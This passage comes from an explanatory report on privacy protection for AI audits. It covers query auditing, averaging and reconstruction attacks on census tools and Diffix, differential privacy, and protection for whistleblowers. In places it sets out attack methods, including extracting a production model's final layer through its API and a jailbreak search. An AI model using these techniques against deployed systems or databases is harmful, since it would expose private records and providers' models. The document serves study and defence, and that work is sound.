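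A cap on the number of questions does little by itself, because the tracker attack on X needs only two. Dobkin and colleagues show that a cap can work when combined with an overlap limit, if it keeps the attacker below the minimum number of questions needed, which their formula gives. They also show that this minimum falls if the attacker already knows some of the values.

Denning and Schlorer see more promise in limiting how finely a question may divide the records. The log covers five subjects and eight languages, which makes 40 combinations with an average of five prompts in each. If the interface required an average of at least 10, it would refuse any question that used both subject and language, including "chemistry, not in Portuguese". It would still answer questions that used only one of them.

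Even when groups are large on average, one may contain a single record. If the log had only one prompt in Icelandic, an attacker could ask about prompts in English or Icelandic, then about prompts in English, and subtract the second answer from the first to learn about the Icelandic prompt. This limit would allow both questions because they specify only language. Denning and Schlorer therefore recommend combining it with a minimum group size and some noise.

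### Checking each question against earlier ones

A more precise method is to keep a list of every question the interface has answered and refuse only those that would complete a calculation. Denning and Schlorer describe an algorithm of this kind by Chin and Ozsoyoglu, called the audit expert. It works on totals, and for the log of 200 prompts it would go like this:

1. Write each answered question as a row of 200 digits, with a 1 for every prompt it covers and a 0 for every other prompt.
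2. When a new question arrives, add its row to the list.
3. Check whether adding, subtracting or scaling the rows can produce one with a single nonzero digit. If so, the answers would expose that prompt, and the interface refuses.

Subtracting the row for "chemistry not in Portuguese" from the row for "chemistry" leaves a single 1, at X, so the interface would answer whichever question came first and refuse the other. The time each check takes grows with the square of the number of records. Denning and Schlorer thought this might be practical for small databases, and a log with a few hundred prompts is small.

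This approach withholds far fewer answers than a general limit on overlap, but which answers it withholds depends on the order of the questions. If a regulator starts by asking about chemistry prompts not in Portuguese, nobody can ever get the total for chemistry. Collecting all the questions beforehand would help only partly, because no fast general method is known for choosing the largest safe set of answers.

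The audit expert can also miss disclosures from a log of failures, because it treats each record as an unknown number that could have any value, whereas a prompt either fails or doesn't. If ten prompts share a disguise and all ten failed, the answer "10" reveals that each one failed. The attacker doesn't have to subtract anything, and the disclosure doesn't show up in the rows.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

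If the interface looks at the true answer before deciding whether to give it, a refusal can reveal that answer. Suppose the interface refuses whenever the count would prove that a particular prompt failed, and an attacker who knows this rule asks how many of the ten prompts with the same disguise failed. The interface gives the count if nine or fewer failed and refuses if all ten did, so the attacker learns from a refusal that the disguise worked every time.

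In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed deciding whether to refuse a question without looking at the true answer. The interface may use only the new question, the earlier questions and the answers it has already given. The method is called "simulatable" because the person asking knows all of these too and could simulate the decision themselves. They therefore learn nothing new from a refusal.

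The audit expert already meets this condition, because its rows depend only on the questions. But a simulatable rule that also covers the case of the ten disguised prompts would have to refuse even if the true count is three, because the interface can't rule out beforehand that all ten failed. The same is true of the 40 chemistry prompts and of any other set, so a strict version of the rule would refuse every question about the number of failures.

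A softer version could refuse only if a revealing answer is reasonably likely. If the interface has already disclosed that 60 of the 200 prompts failed, and failures are independent of each other, the chance that a given ten all failed is about

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or six in a million, and the interface could safely answer. But prompts with the same disguise probably don't fail independently, since a disguise that works once is likely to work again. The interface would therefore underestimate the risk for the questions that interest attackers most.

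Later researchers tried to refuse fewer questions and to cover more kinds of question. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014), for example, proposes a method for mixed questions about sums, maximums and minimums in which refusals don't leak information. But a database still can't give exact statistics on any group a user chooses and also keep every record completely secret, a conflict that Denning and colleagues described in 1979.

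### Questions to the model itself

An auditor with black-box access queries the model rather than a log, so the developer may worry that the answers will reveal the model's weights.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that part of a commercial model can be extracted using only ordinary access through an API, the interface through which customers' programs send queries. For under $20, they extracted the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from ambiguities that don't affect the output. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

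The attack relies on how a language model's final layer works. This layer takes an internal list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is much larger than the width, the scores can't vary freely.

Take a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three words. Three queries might give these scores:

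| Query | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The scores for C are twice those for A plus three times those for B. The scores for any further query would also be a combination of those for A and B, so the attacker can infer that the width is two. For babbage, with a width of 2,048, the same test needs more than 2,048 sets of scores. The audit expert uses the same kind of algebra to protect a log by checking which rows are combinations of others.

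One layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run a copy. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder. But *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) extended model stealing to commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

A provider can defend itself by giving out less information about the scores or by capping the number of queries, but both measures also affect auditors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists attacks guided by the model's output probabilities among the tests that auditors can run with grey-box but not black-box access. A provider that hides the probabilities from everyone therefore prevents auditors from running those attacks.

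### Several accounts working together

Limiting the number of questions per account fails if one person can use several accounts. In the chemistry example, one account could ask about all 40 prompts and another about the 39 not in Portuguese, with each account asking only one question.

The interface therefore has to check each question against earlier questions from all accounts, and against any published reports. As a result, a regulator's question may block a journalist's, even when both are honest users. Someone who wanted to keep an embarrassing total secret could also block requests for it by asking for nearly the same total first.

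With noisy answers, several accounts together can learn more than a single account can, but the leakage grows more slowly. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) studies AI services that search a customer's documents and pass the results to a language model. In the systems it analyses, the service adds random error to the search scores to keep any account from telling whether a particular document is in the collection. A number called epsilon limits how much an account can learn, and a smaller epsilon means more protection.

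Colluding accounts can pool their results, and the errors partly cancel out because they are independent. Burnat found that the joint epsilon grows roughly with the square root of the number of accounts. If each account has an epsilon of 1, the joint epsilon is about 3.16 for ten accounts and 7.07 for fifty. To keep the joint epsilon at 1 for ten accounts, the provider would have to limit each account to an epsilon of 1/√10, or about 0.32.

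Burnat tested the prediction by simulating an attacker who tries to tell whether a document is present. At an epsilon of 4 per account, the attacker scored 0.531 with one account and 0.638 with twenty, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This attacker saw the noisy scores. An attacker who saw only the results users normally get did little better than guessing in a search of a million passages. The formula therefore gives a worst case, and real leakage may be much smaller.

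The result also applies only to accounts that can search the same documents, such as those of employees at one company. Outsiders learn nothing about the collection unless the access controls fail. A provider using the formula must estimate how many accounts might collude, and Burnat acknowledges that his method for doing this may miss accounts that deliberately vary their behaviour. The problem should be easier to manage in audits, where a developer usually deals with a few known organisations, than in a service that anyone can join.

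### What an audit loses when its queries are capped

A cap makes it harder to find rare failures. If a model gives an unsafe answer to one in every 1,000 requests of some kind, an auditor who tries 500 random requests has a 39% chance of seeing at least one:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

In the other 61% of cases, the auditor sees no failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the auditor would need about 3,000 requests.

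A cap hinders searches for jailbreaks even more, since testers have to try an attack, study the response and adjust. If a cap had stopped AISI's seven-hour search for a universal jailbreak after one hour, the testers would have found nothing and might have reported the system as much safer than it was. A real attacker may face no cap, especially if they use several accounts.

Some problems are hard to find no matter how many queries an auditor makes. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor who can only query a system can't test its input and output filters separately from the model. With white-box access, auditors can search for attacks more efficiently and retrain the model to look for hidden harmful abilities, so this access can partly make up for a tight cap on queries.

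More queries also don't help if they describe the wrong people. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They then tested its fairness on people from each of the other states, as an auditor might who didn't know where the training data came from. They measured the gap between the shares of men and women whom the model predicted to be high earners. The true gap was 0.01, but the auditor's estimate was wrong by about 0.13 on average. By a common rule, a gap of up to 0.2 is acceptable. With data from six of the states, including Nebraska and Utah, the auditor would have wrongly concluded that the model was unfair.

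Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose replacing repeated queries with a single dataset. The auditor tells the company how many records it needs and which group it wants to check. The company runs its model on its own data, then either adds noise to the records or creates artificial ones with similar statistics, and gives the result to the auditor. The auditor can calculate any number of statistics from this data without weakening the privacy guarantee, so the company doesn't need to limit or check its questions. But because the auditor never queries the model, it has to trust that the company used the real model and reported its predictions honestly.

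## Adding noise and differential privacy

An interface that adds noise (deliberate error) to its answers can refuse fewer questions than one that gives exact answers, because an attacker who subtracts one answer from another gets an unreliable result.

### Rounding, swapping and random error

The simplest kind of noise is rounding. If the interface to the log of 200 test prompts rounds every count to the nearest five, the two chemistry questions that exposed prompt X both return 10 instead of their true answers, 9 and 8. Subtracting one answer from the other no longer exposes prompt X.

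The attacker can get around the rounding by adding the same unrelated prompts to both questions. If the extra group had four failures, the true counts are 13 and 12, and the interface returns 15 and 10. The two answers can differ only if X failed. The attacker doesn't need to know how many failures the extra group had and can keep trying different groups, because if X failed, about one group in five will put the two counts on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

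Swapping, which the Census Bureau used from 1990 to 2010, alters the records before anyone counts them, so repeating a question reveals nothing new. But according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, the Bureau still keeps the size of the error it introduced in 2010 confidential, so honest researchers can't allow for it in their calculations.

The interface could instead add a random number to each answer. If it draws a new number every time, an attacker can repeat the question and average the answers. Noise of −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely, has a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of about 0.8. After 100 repeats, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.08. To prevent this, the interface could add the same random number whenever someone asks the same question, but researchers broke two well-known systems that did so.

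### The attack on TableBuilder

The Australian Bureau of Statistics lets the public make tables from census data with an online tool called TableBuilder. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) describes how the tool adds a random whole number from a fixed range, such as −2 to 2, and returns zero for very small counts. If exactly the same people contribute to two answers, the tool adds the same number to both, so rewording a question doesn't produce new noise.

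An attacker can still ask different questions whose true answers add up to the same total. In the log of 200 prompts, 60 failed. The attacker divides the eight languages into two groups, asks for the failures in each group and adds the two answers. Another division covers different sets of prompts and so gets new noise. There are 127 ways to divide eight languages into two groups. If the noise ranges from −2 to 2, the sum of two answers has a standard deviation of 2, and the average over all 127 divisions has a standard deviation of

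2/√127 ≈ 0.18.

Rounding that average to the nearest whole number gives the true total more than 99% of the time, if no count is small enough for the tool to replace with zero. Attackers can also recover those small counts by including them in larger groups and subtracting. Once they have exact counts, the tracker attack works as before.

Asghar and Kaafar tested their attack on TableBuilder's algorithm with synthetic data, partly because they thought it wrong to attack real census records. With noise of up to 2 in either direction, they needed 400 questions per value to recover the true counts for a whole column of more than 107 values. They could also tell real zeros from suppressed counts. Keeping the noise range secret would not have helped much, since they could work out a range of −5 to 5 with 200 questions more than 95% of the time. They concluded that the soundest defence is to add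 more noise as the number of questions grows.

### The attacks on Diffix

Aircloak promised that its commercial product, Diffix, would allow unlimited questions with little noise. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) explains that for every condition in a question, such as "aged 37", Diffix added two random numbers to the answer, each with a standard deviation of 1. One number depended only on the wording of the condition, while the other also depended on which people the question covered. Aircloak called the noise "sticky" because the same question always got the same noise.

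Gadotti and colleagues realised that if the noise depends on who is in a group, it gives away information about who is in the group. Suppose an attacker knows five facts that together single out Bob in a medical database, and wants to know whether he has a certain illness. The attacker asks two questions:

- How many people without the illness share four of these facts with Bob?
- How many people without the illness share those four facts but differ from Bob on the fifth?

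If Bob has the illness, neither question covers him. Both then cover the same people, so most of the noise is identical and cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. The difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If Bob doesn't have the illness, only the first question covers him. All the noise that depends on the people covered then differs between the two answers, and the standard deviation rises to about 3.5. A large difference therefore suggests that Bob doesn't have the illness.

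A single pair of questions gives only weak evidence, but the attacker can gather more by leaving out a different fact each time and adding conditions that don't change the meaning. With a refined version of the attack, Gadotti and colleagues could target at least 93% of the people in four real datasets. They guessed the private fact correctly 93.3% to 97.1% of the time, with a median of 304 questions per person. Another version, which used at most 32 questions per person, was right 91.7% of the time for about half the people, so only a very low cap on questions would have stopped it.

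Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, recovered a whole column of data at once. Aircloak had offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks, and one of its test databases held 827 real loans from a Czech bank. Cohen and Nissim knew the clients' ID numbers and wanted to find out which loans had a particular status. They attacked in three steps:

1. They asked how many loans with that status belonged to each of many random-looking sets of clients. Diffix added more noise for longer questions, so they defined each set with a short formula applied to the ID number.
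2. They collected 3,500 answers, with errors that had a standard deviation of 4.
3. They had a computer give each client a value between 0 and 1 so that the values disagreed as little as possible with the 3,500 answers overall, then rounded each value to 0 or 1.

They did this for four groups of 73 to 142 clients and got every loan right. In a simulation with 100 records and the same amount of noise, accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 questions and 99% at 2,050. Each calculation took less than four seconds on a laptop.

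Aircloak said it had fixed the weaknesses. This attack depends on choosing which people a count covers, and a later version, described in *Diffix Elm* (2022), no longer lets users do that. However, *QuerySnout* (2022) presents a program that automatically searches for revealing combinations of questions. It matched or beat experts' hand-designed attacks against both systems, and in one set of tests it guessed correctly about 79% of the time against Diffix and 85% against TableBuilder.

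### How much noise is needed

Dinur and Nissim had already proved in 2003 that systems like these would fail. They considered a database of *n* yes-or-no records and an attacker who can ask how many records in any subset are "yes". As Cohen and Nissim summarise the result, the attacker can reconstruct all but a small fraction of the records if the errors in the answers are much smaller than √*n*.

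For the log of 200 prompts, √*n* is about 14. Suppose an attacker has a guess at the whole log that is wrong about 50 of the prompts. If the attacker picks half the prompts at random, the number of failures under the guess will typically differ from the true number by about

√50/2 ≈ 3.5.

If the interface's answers are never off by more than 1, most such questions will show that the guess is wrong. After enough questions, the only guesses left are nearly correct.

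Errors of about √*n* are a minimum and don't make a system safe by themselves. If the errors are independent, an attacker who can ask unlimited questions can average out any amount of noise. The minimum error is also proportionally larger for small databases. For a log of 200 prompts, √*n* is about 14, or 7% of the log, while for a million people it is 1,000, or 0.1%. AI evaluations often have only a few hundred prompts, so noise distorts their results more than it would distort a census.

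The amount of noise a system needs depends on all the queries it will ever answer. TableBuilder and Diffix had no way to track that total.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, is a way to keep track of it. Bailie and Gong (2023), in *Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Take any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and a method *M* that publishes statistics with random noise. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

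P[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*].

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. If ε is zero, the result doesn't depend on the data. If it is 0.5, then e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely when prompt X failed as when it didn't. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that X failed can end up at most 62% sure. With an ε of 5, the attacker could become 99% sure.

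The differential privacy guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every other record, and even if they know exactly how the method works, apart from the random numbers it drew. An agency can therefore publish the method, and researchers can allow for the noise in their analyses, whereas they can't correct for swapping.

TableBuilder's noise doesn't meet the definition for any epsilon. If the noise never exceeds 2, an answer of 11 is possible for a database with 9 failures but impossible for one with 8, so no finite e^ε is large enough. To satisfy the definition, the noise must be able to take any value, though large values can be very rare.

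The usual method for counts is the Laplace mechanism. It adds a random number *z* with the probability density

(1/2*b*) × e^(−|*z*|/*b*), where *b* = Δ/ε.

Here Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the answer. For a count of failures, Δ is 1. The noise's density is highest at zero and falls by the same proportion with each unit of distance from it. Changing one record moves the true count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any published number by at most a factor of e^(1/*b*), or e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × *b*.

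### A worked example

Suppose a model fails 30 of 400 test prompts, a rate of 7.5%, and the auditor publishes the count with an epsilon of 0.5. Then *b* is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 prompts. The noise is just as large for a category with only 20 prompts, where it matters far more:

| What the auditor publishes | Standard deviation in prompts | In percentage points | Epsilon spent |
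| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures among all 400 prompts | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Failures in a category of 20 prompts | 2.8 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Average of 100 noisy counts for that category | 0.28 | 1.4 | 50 |

The published number will be within six prompts of the truth 95% of the time. For the whole test, that means a rate between 6% and 9%, which is still informative. For the category of 20 prompts, an error of six prompts is 30 percentage points, so the published rate gives readers almost no information.

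The averaging attack in the last row of the table still removes the noise, but the method now counts the privacy lost with each answer. By a rule called composition, the epsilons of separate releases add up, so 100 answers at 0.5 each total 50. At that level e^ε is about 5 followed by 21 zeros, which gives no protection. An auditor who sets a total budget of 1 can give two such answers and must then stop permanently. The rule covers any mix of questions from any number of accounts, so the interface doesn't need to detect which combinations are dangerous. For some kinds of noise, statisticians can prove that the total is lower than the simple sum, as Burnat did for colluding accounts.

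Counts that cover different prompts can share a privacy budget. If the 400 prompts fall into 20 non-overlapping categories, changing one prompt's result affects only one category's count. The auditor can therefore publish all 20 counts at a total epsilon of 0.5 instead of 10. Each count, expressed as a percentage of the prompts in its category, still has a typical error of 14 percentage points.

Protection weakens for groups of records. If two databases differ in *k* records, the limit is e^(*k*ε). Suppose ten of the prompts use the same disguise and would either all pass or all fail. For the group, the effective epsilon is 10 × 0.5 = 5, and the limit rises from 1.65 to about 148. The noise still hides the result for any one prompt, but ten extra failures are 3.5 times the noise's standard deviation. An attacker who knows the other results could therefore probably tell whether the disguise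 works.

### Dividing one budget in the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau used a program called TopDown to apply differential privacy to the 2020 census. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) calls this one of the largest uses of differential privacy by an organisation that holds the original records. The Bureau had to protect counts for millions of city blocks while publishing accurate figures for states, counties and towns.

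It could have added noise to every block and then added up the blocks, but the errors would have accumulated. The same thing happens in the AI example. If the auditor adds up the 20 noisy category counts to get a total, the noise in that total has a standard deviation of

2.8 × √20 ≈ 12.6 prompts,

or 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points if the auditor adds noise to the total directly. The auditor could instead spend half the budget on the total and half on the categories. The typical error would then be 1.4 points for the total and 28 points for each category.

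The Bureau divided its budget in a similar way, across more levels:

1. A committee of Bureau officials set the overall budget. It gave each geographic level a share and divided that share among groups of tables. The shares add up to the overall budget.
2. TopDown took noisy counts for the whole country and adjusted them so that they were consistent with each other and contained no negative numbers or fractions.
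3. It did the same for states and then for smaller and smaller areas, and made the counts in each area add up to the figures for the larger area around it.
4. It turned the block counts into artificial individual records, from which the Bureau's existing software produced the tables.

TopDown adds noise from a bell-shaped distribution and measures privacy loss with rho instead of epsilon, but the losses add up in the same way. Until the original records become public in 2092, the Bureau has to count the privacy loss from everything it publishes using the 2020 responses.

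Starting at the top also helps with empty cells. The tables for drawing electoral districts sort people into 252 combinations of age group, race and ethnicity, but the average block with housing had 56 residents, so most of a block's cells are zero. Adding noise to each cell separately would add many people who don't exist. If TopDown finds nobody with a given combination in a larger area, it also puts zero for that combination in every block inside that area.

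In the Bureau's tests on the 2010 data, differential privacy was both safer and more accurate than heavy swapping. In counts by age group, heavy swapping caused errors 26 to 39 times as large as those from differential privacy.

### Objections from people who use the census

Many users of census data were unhappy with the change. Until 2010 the Bureau had published the population of each block as counted. In 2020 it added noise to the population of every area smaller than a state. It did not alter state populations, the number of homes in each block, or the number and type of places such as prisons and dormitories. The Bureau's reason for adding noise was that exact totals help attackers. If attackers know that a block has exactly seven residents, every reconstruction must contain seven records for that block. If the published total could be off by a few, many more reconstructions are possible.

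*Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, by Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, describes how Census Bureau statisticians used to make many separate decisions about which tables to suppress and which records to swap. Differential privacy reduced most of these to choosing a privacy budget and dividing it up. Demographers and voting-rights advocates knew a lot about census data but often couldn't follow the new system, and computer scientists gained influence at their expense. The Bureau published far more about its method than before but didn't win the trust it had hoped for. Abdu and colleagues argue that it explained the technical design but left too little room for debate about the value judgements behind it. A regulator or customer reading an AI audit would have similar trouble judging whether a privacy budget (epsilon) of 0.5 was sensible.

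Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported in June that a new order from the Trump administration bans the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise to protect privacy. Census officials later conceded that the ban would make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026), in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, warned that researchers might also get less data from the American Community Survey, which health policy research relies on. Agencies that can't add noise have to protect privacy with coarser tables and suppression.

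### When the total is the dangerous fact

Differential privacy protects individual records and deliberately leaves general conclusions intact. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* illustrates this with a 1950s study that followed 187,866 American men and linked smoking to lung cancer. A man born in the 1980s who smokes may pay more for life insurance because of that finding, but the study can't have breached his confidentiality, because he wasn't alive to take part. A rule that prevented this financial harm would have to suppress the finding that smoking causes cancer.

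The general conclusion of an AI audit may be what an attacker wants. Suppose an auditor gives two models the same 40 chemistry prompts, and one fails 4 while the other fails 36. With an epsilon of 0.5 for each model, the noise in the difference of 32 failures has a standard deviation of only 4. Readers can still tell which model to use for dangerous chemistry, even though the differential privacy guarantee holds for every prompt.

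The auditor could try to hide the difference by treating the 32 prompts as a group. To limit the effective epsilon for the group to 0.5, the epsilon for each prompt would have to be

0.5/32 ≈ 0.016.

The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 90 prompts, more than twice the number of prompts in the test. Both an attacker and a customer trying to avoid the weaker model would learn almost nothing from the result.

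Adding noise can't make it safe to publish that a model is weak in a dangerous area, so the auditor has to decide on other grounds whether to publish that finding.

### Limiting the leakage of dangerous knowledge

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) try to measure and limit the leakage of dangerous knowledge directly. They study models' replies to users, so their work applies to audit reports only by analogy. They argue that checking each reply separately isn't enough, because individually harmless replies can together answer a harmful question.

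Suppose an adversary has a harmful question, and *a* is a dangerous answer to it. Let *p*(*a*) be the adversary's confidence in that answer beforehand and *p*(*a*|*h*) the confidence after seeing a set of replies *h*. The leakage is

*p*(*a*|*h*) × log[*p*(*a*|*h*)/*p*(*a*)],

added up over all the dangerous answers and averaged over the replies that the system might give. A system satisfies what Glukhov and colleagues call (*k*, ε)-information censorship if this leakage is at most ε, whatever *k* questions the adversary asks and whichever of a specified set of prior beliefs they start with. This epsilon limits a gain in knowledge and isn't comparable with the privacy budget in differential privacy.

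For a multiple-choice question with four options, an adversary who is guessing gives the right answer a probability of 0.25. If the replies raise this to 0.9, the leakage is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25) ≈ 1.15.

Multiplying by the final confidence makes the measure depend on how sure the adversary ends up. Raising confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold increases, but the leakage is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Replies that make the adversary more confident in a harmless answer don't add to the leakage, because the measure counts only dangerous answers.

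Glukhov and colleagues also describe a simple way to meet the limit, ε. The system gives the model's real reply with probability *t* and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty message. It sets *t* to ε divided by the most a single reply could leak. If that maximum is 1.15 and ε is 0.1, then *t* is about 0.09, so users get a real reply less than one time in ten.

The leakage limits for separate replies add up, with an extra term if the replies depend on each other. Even without that term, keeping the total leakage from ten replies to 0.1 means allowing only 0.01 for each, so *t* falls below 1%. Wherever the system applies this method, its replies become less useful to honest users in the same proportion. Glukhov and colleagues prove that other methods face a trade-off too. If what an honest user wants to know follows from the dangerous knowledge, no method that meets the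 limit can give the user much information, apart from evidence for harmless answers.

In an audit, the dangerous question might be which of eight models most readily helps with weapons. An attacker with no prior information gives each model a probability of 1/8. A published ranking would reveal the answer, a leakage of ln 8 ≈ 2.08. To keep the average leakage to 0.1, the auditor could publish the ranking only about 5% of the time. Customers and regulators also want to know which model is weakest, so they would lose as much information as the attacker.

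Unlike differential privacy, the definition also requires someone to list the dangerous answers in advance and describe what adversaries might already believe. Glukhov and colleagues could do this in their experiments because they used multiple-choice questions with known answers. It would be much harder for an audit report, where nobody can be sure which details will be useful to adversaries.

### Protecting whistleblowers

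Differential privacy works better when the secret is something one person did. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) consider an auditor who uses confidential reports from employees to decide which company to audit next. EU law protects people who report breaches of its AI Act, but if an audit begins soon after a problem that only a few employees knew about, the company may still guess that one of them reported it.

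Richter and Kusner treat one report as the record to protect. Companies see only the sequence of audits, and the auditor adds enough randomness that the report raises the probability of any set of possible sequences by at most δ. Richter and Kusner prove that seeing the audits then raises a company's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed the report by at most δ/2. If δ is 0.1, a company that would otherwise be right half the time can be right at most 55% of the time.

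The traditional way to do this is randomised response, in which the auditor usually picks a company at random and only sometimes picks the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that this is never much better than ignoring the reports. With two companies, a purely random choice is wrong 50% of the time, and randomised response with a delta of 0.1 is wrong at least 40% of the time, even if one company has a hundred reports and the other has none.

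Their alternative is to add noise to a running count of the reports about each company, audit the company with the highest noisy count and then restart its count. A large lead can now outweigh the noise. For an auditor who plans 12 audits with a delta of 0.1, their formula gives these chances of picking the wrong one of two companies in the first audit:

| Reports about company A | Reports about company B | Chance of auditing B |
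| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 35% |
| 10 | 0 | 10% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.5% |

The method does well when there are many reports, but with three reports it is only slightly better than randomised response. A serious problem inside an AI company might produce only one or two reports, and the auditor would then have to accept either weaker protection for employees or a nearly random choice.

The auditor can safely act on the total here, unlike in the chemistry example. A company with 20 reports against it should expect an audit, and the audit doesn't expose any individual who filed a report.

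Richter and Kusner tested the method only in simulations. It protects each report separately, so the limit for someone who files three reports is 3δ. With a δ of 0.1, the company's chance of guessing correctly could then rise by 15 percentage points instead of 5. The method also assumes that the auditor keeps the reports secret. It can't help an employee whom the company identifies in other ways, for example from a log of who opened a document.

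## What noisy results cost the audit

Noise and missing data can lead an auditor to misjudge a system, and a developer who knows where the measurements are poor can neglect those areas. But noise can also help an audit by keeping a developer from using repeated scores to learn a hidden test.

### How privacy measures change the findings

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits to find out which privacy measures distort the results. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, used two public datasets:

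- **Parole:** 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015. A model predicted who would reoffend within three years.
- **Insurance:** 221,702 people on low incomes in the state of New York, surveyed between 2015 and 2018. A model predicted who had public health insurance.

The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records and audited it on the rest for differences between racial groups. In the parole audit, for example, they compared the shares of Black and White people whom the model labelled as likely to reoffend. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the data and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each difference. Then they gave the auditor worse data and counted how many of the new estimates fell inside the original intervals.

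The auditor had one of three levels of access. With the least access, they saw only totals for each group with Laplace noise added, such as the number of people the model wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend. With more access, they saw individual records and the model's predictions. At the third level, they saw individual records but no predictions, so they had to train their own copy of the model.

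The table shows results for versions of the datasets in which Zaccour and colleagues had created a large racial difference. For the last three rows, the auditor could get the model's predictions.

| What the auditor received | Estimates inside the interval, parole | Estimates inside the interval, insurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy totals from all audit records, epsilon 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy totals from all audit records, epsilon 0.05 | 63% | 73% |
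| Noisy totals from 1,000 records, epsilon 0.5 | 41% | 8% |
| A random 30% of the records | 65% | 64% |
| All records, with 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | under 1% | 5% |
| Artificial records from three different generators | under 1% | under 1% |

An estimate outside the interval can still lead to the right conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues thought an auditor using noisy totals from 1,000 records, with an epsilon of 0.5, was very unlikely to misread the result, even though most estimates fell outside the interval.

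Small samples are more likely to show a difference in the wrong direction when the true difference is small. In one parole audit without noise, the model disadvantaged Black people by 7 percentage points, but in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, it appeared to disadvantage White people instead. Noise at an epsilon of 0.5 adds an error of only about one percentage point to a difference measured on 1,000 people, so the sample is a bigger concern than the noise at that level. At an epsilon of 0.05, the noise adds an error of about ten points, which is larger than the 7-point difference.

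Artificial records did worst. They made any real difference between the groups look smaller, and one generator, PrivBayes, produced data that suggested equal treatment whether or not the groups were treated equally. This is a reason for caution about the proposal by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, under which a company could give the auditor artificial records instead of letting them query the model.

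Records that leave out some of a model's inputs can also mislead an auditor who has to run the model on them. When Zaccour and colleagues removed the least important inputs, the insurance audit became unreliable after two or three removals, while the parole audit stayed reliable with five to seven removed. Auditors often don't have a full list of the model's inputs, so they may not notice that any are missing.

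Totals can be enough to expose discrimination. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared how a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits had treated men and women. The institute had only totals and couldn't query the model, but its findings served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the Dutch government.

Totals can't show why a difference exists, and they don't let an auditor examine a group that nobody thought to count. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), Zaccour and colleagues' summary of their study, recommends publishing totals as a minimum and also giving auditors secure access to real individual records. Their evidence supports this recommendation for simple comparisons between large groups. They tested each problem separately, but a dataset with several at once would probably be unusable.

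### Small groups and rare failures

Laplace noise distorts the rates of small groups most, as it did for the category of 20 prompts. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) illustrates this with groups of 10,000 and 100 people, and puts the noise at ten times larger for the smaller group. That ratio is right for ordinary sampling error, but for Laplace noise the ratio is a hundred. If the true rate is 10%, the typical errors in percentage points are:

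| Group size | Sampling error | Noise, epsilon 0.5 | Noise, epsilon 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 3 | 2.8 | 28 |

If epsilon is 0.5, an auditor can therefore ignore the noise for the large group, but for the small group the noise is about as large as the sampling error. Audits that combine characteristics, for example by looking at older Black women, produce many small groups.

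Rare failures are hard to find for a similar reason. Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 prompts in each of ten hazard categories and gets one failure in each. Without noise, a single failure proves that the model can fail. With an epsilon of 0.5, a category with no failures could easily have a published count of 1 or 2. To keep false alarms down to 5%, the auditor should react only to counts above

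2 × ln 10 ≈ 4.6.

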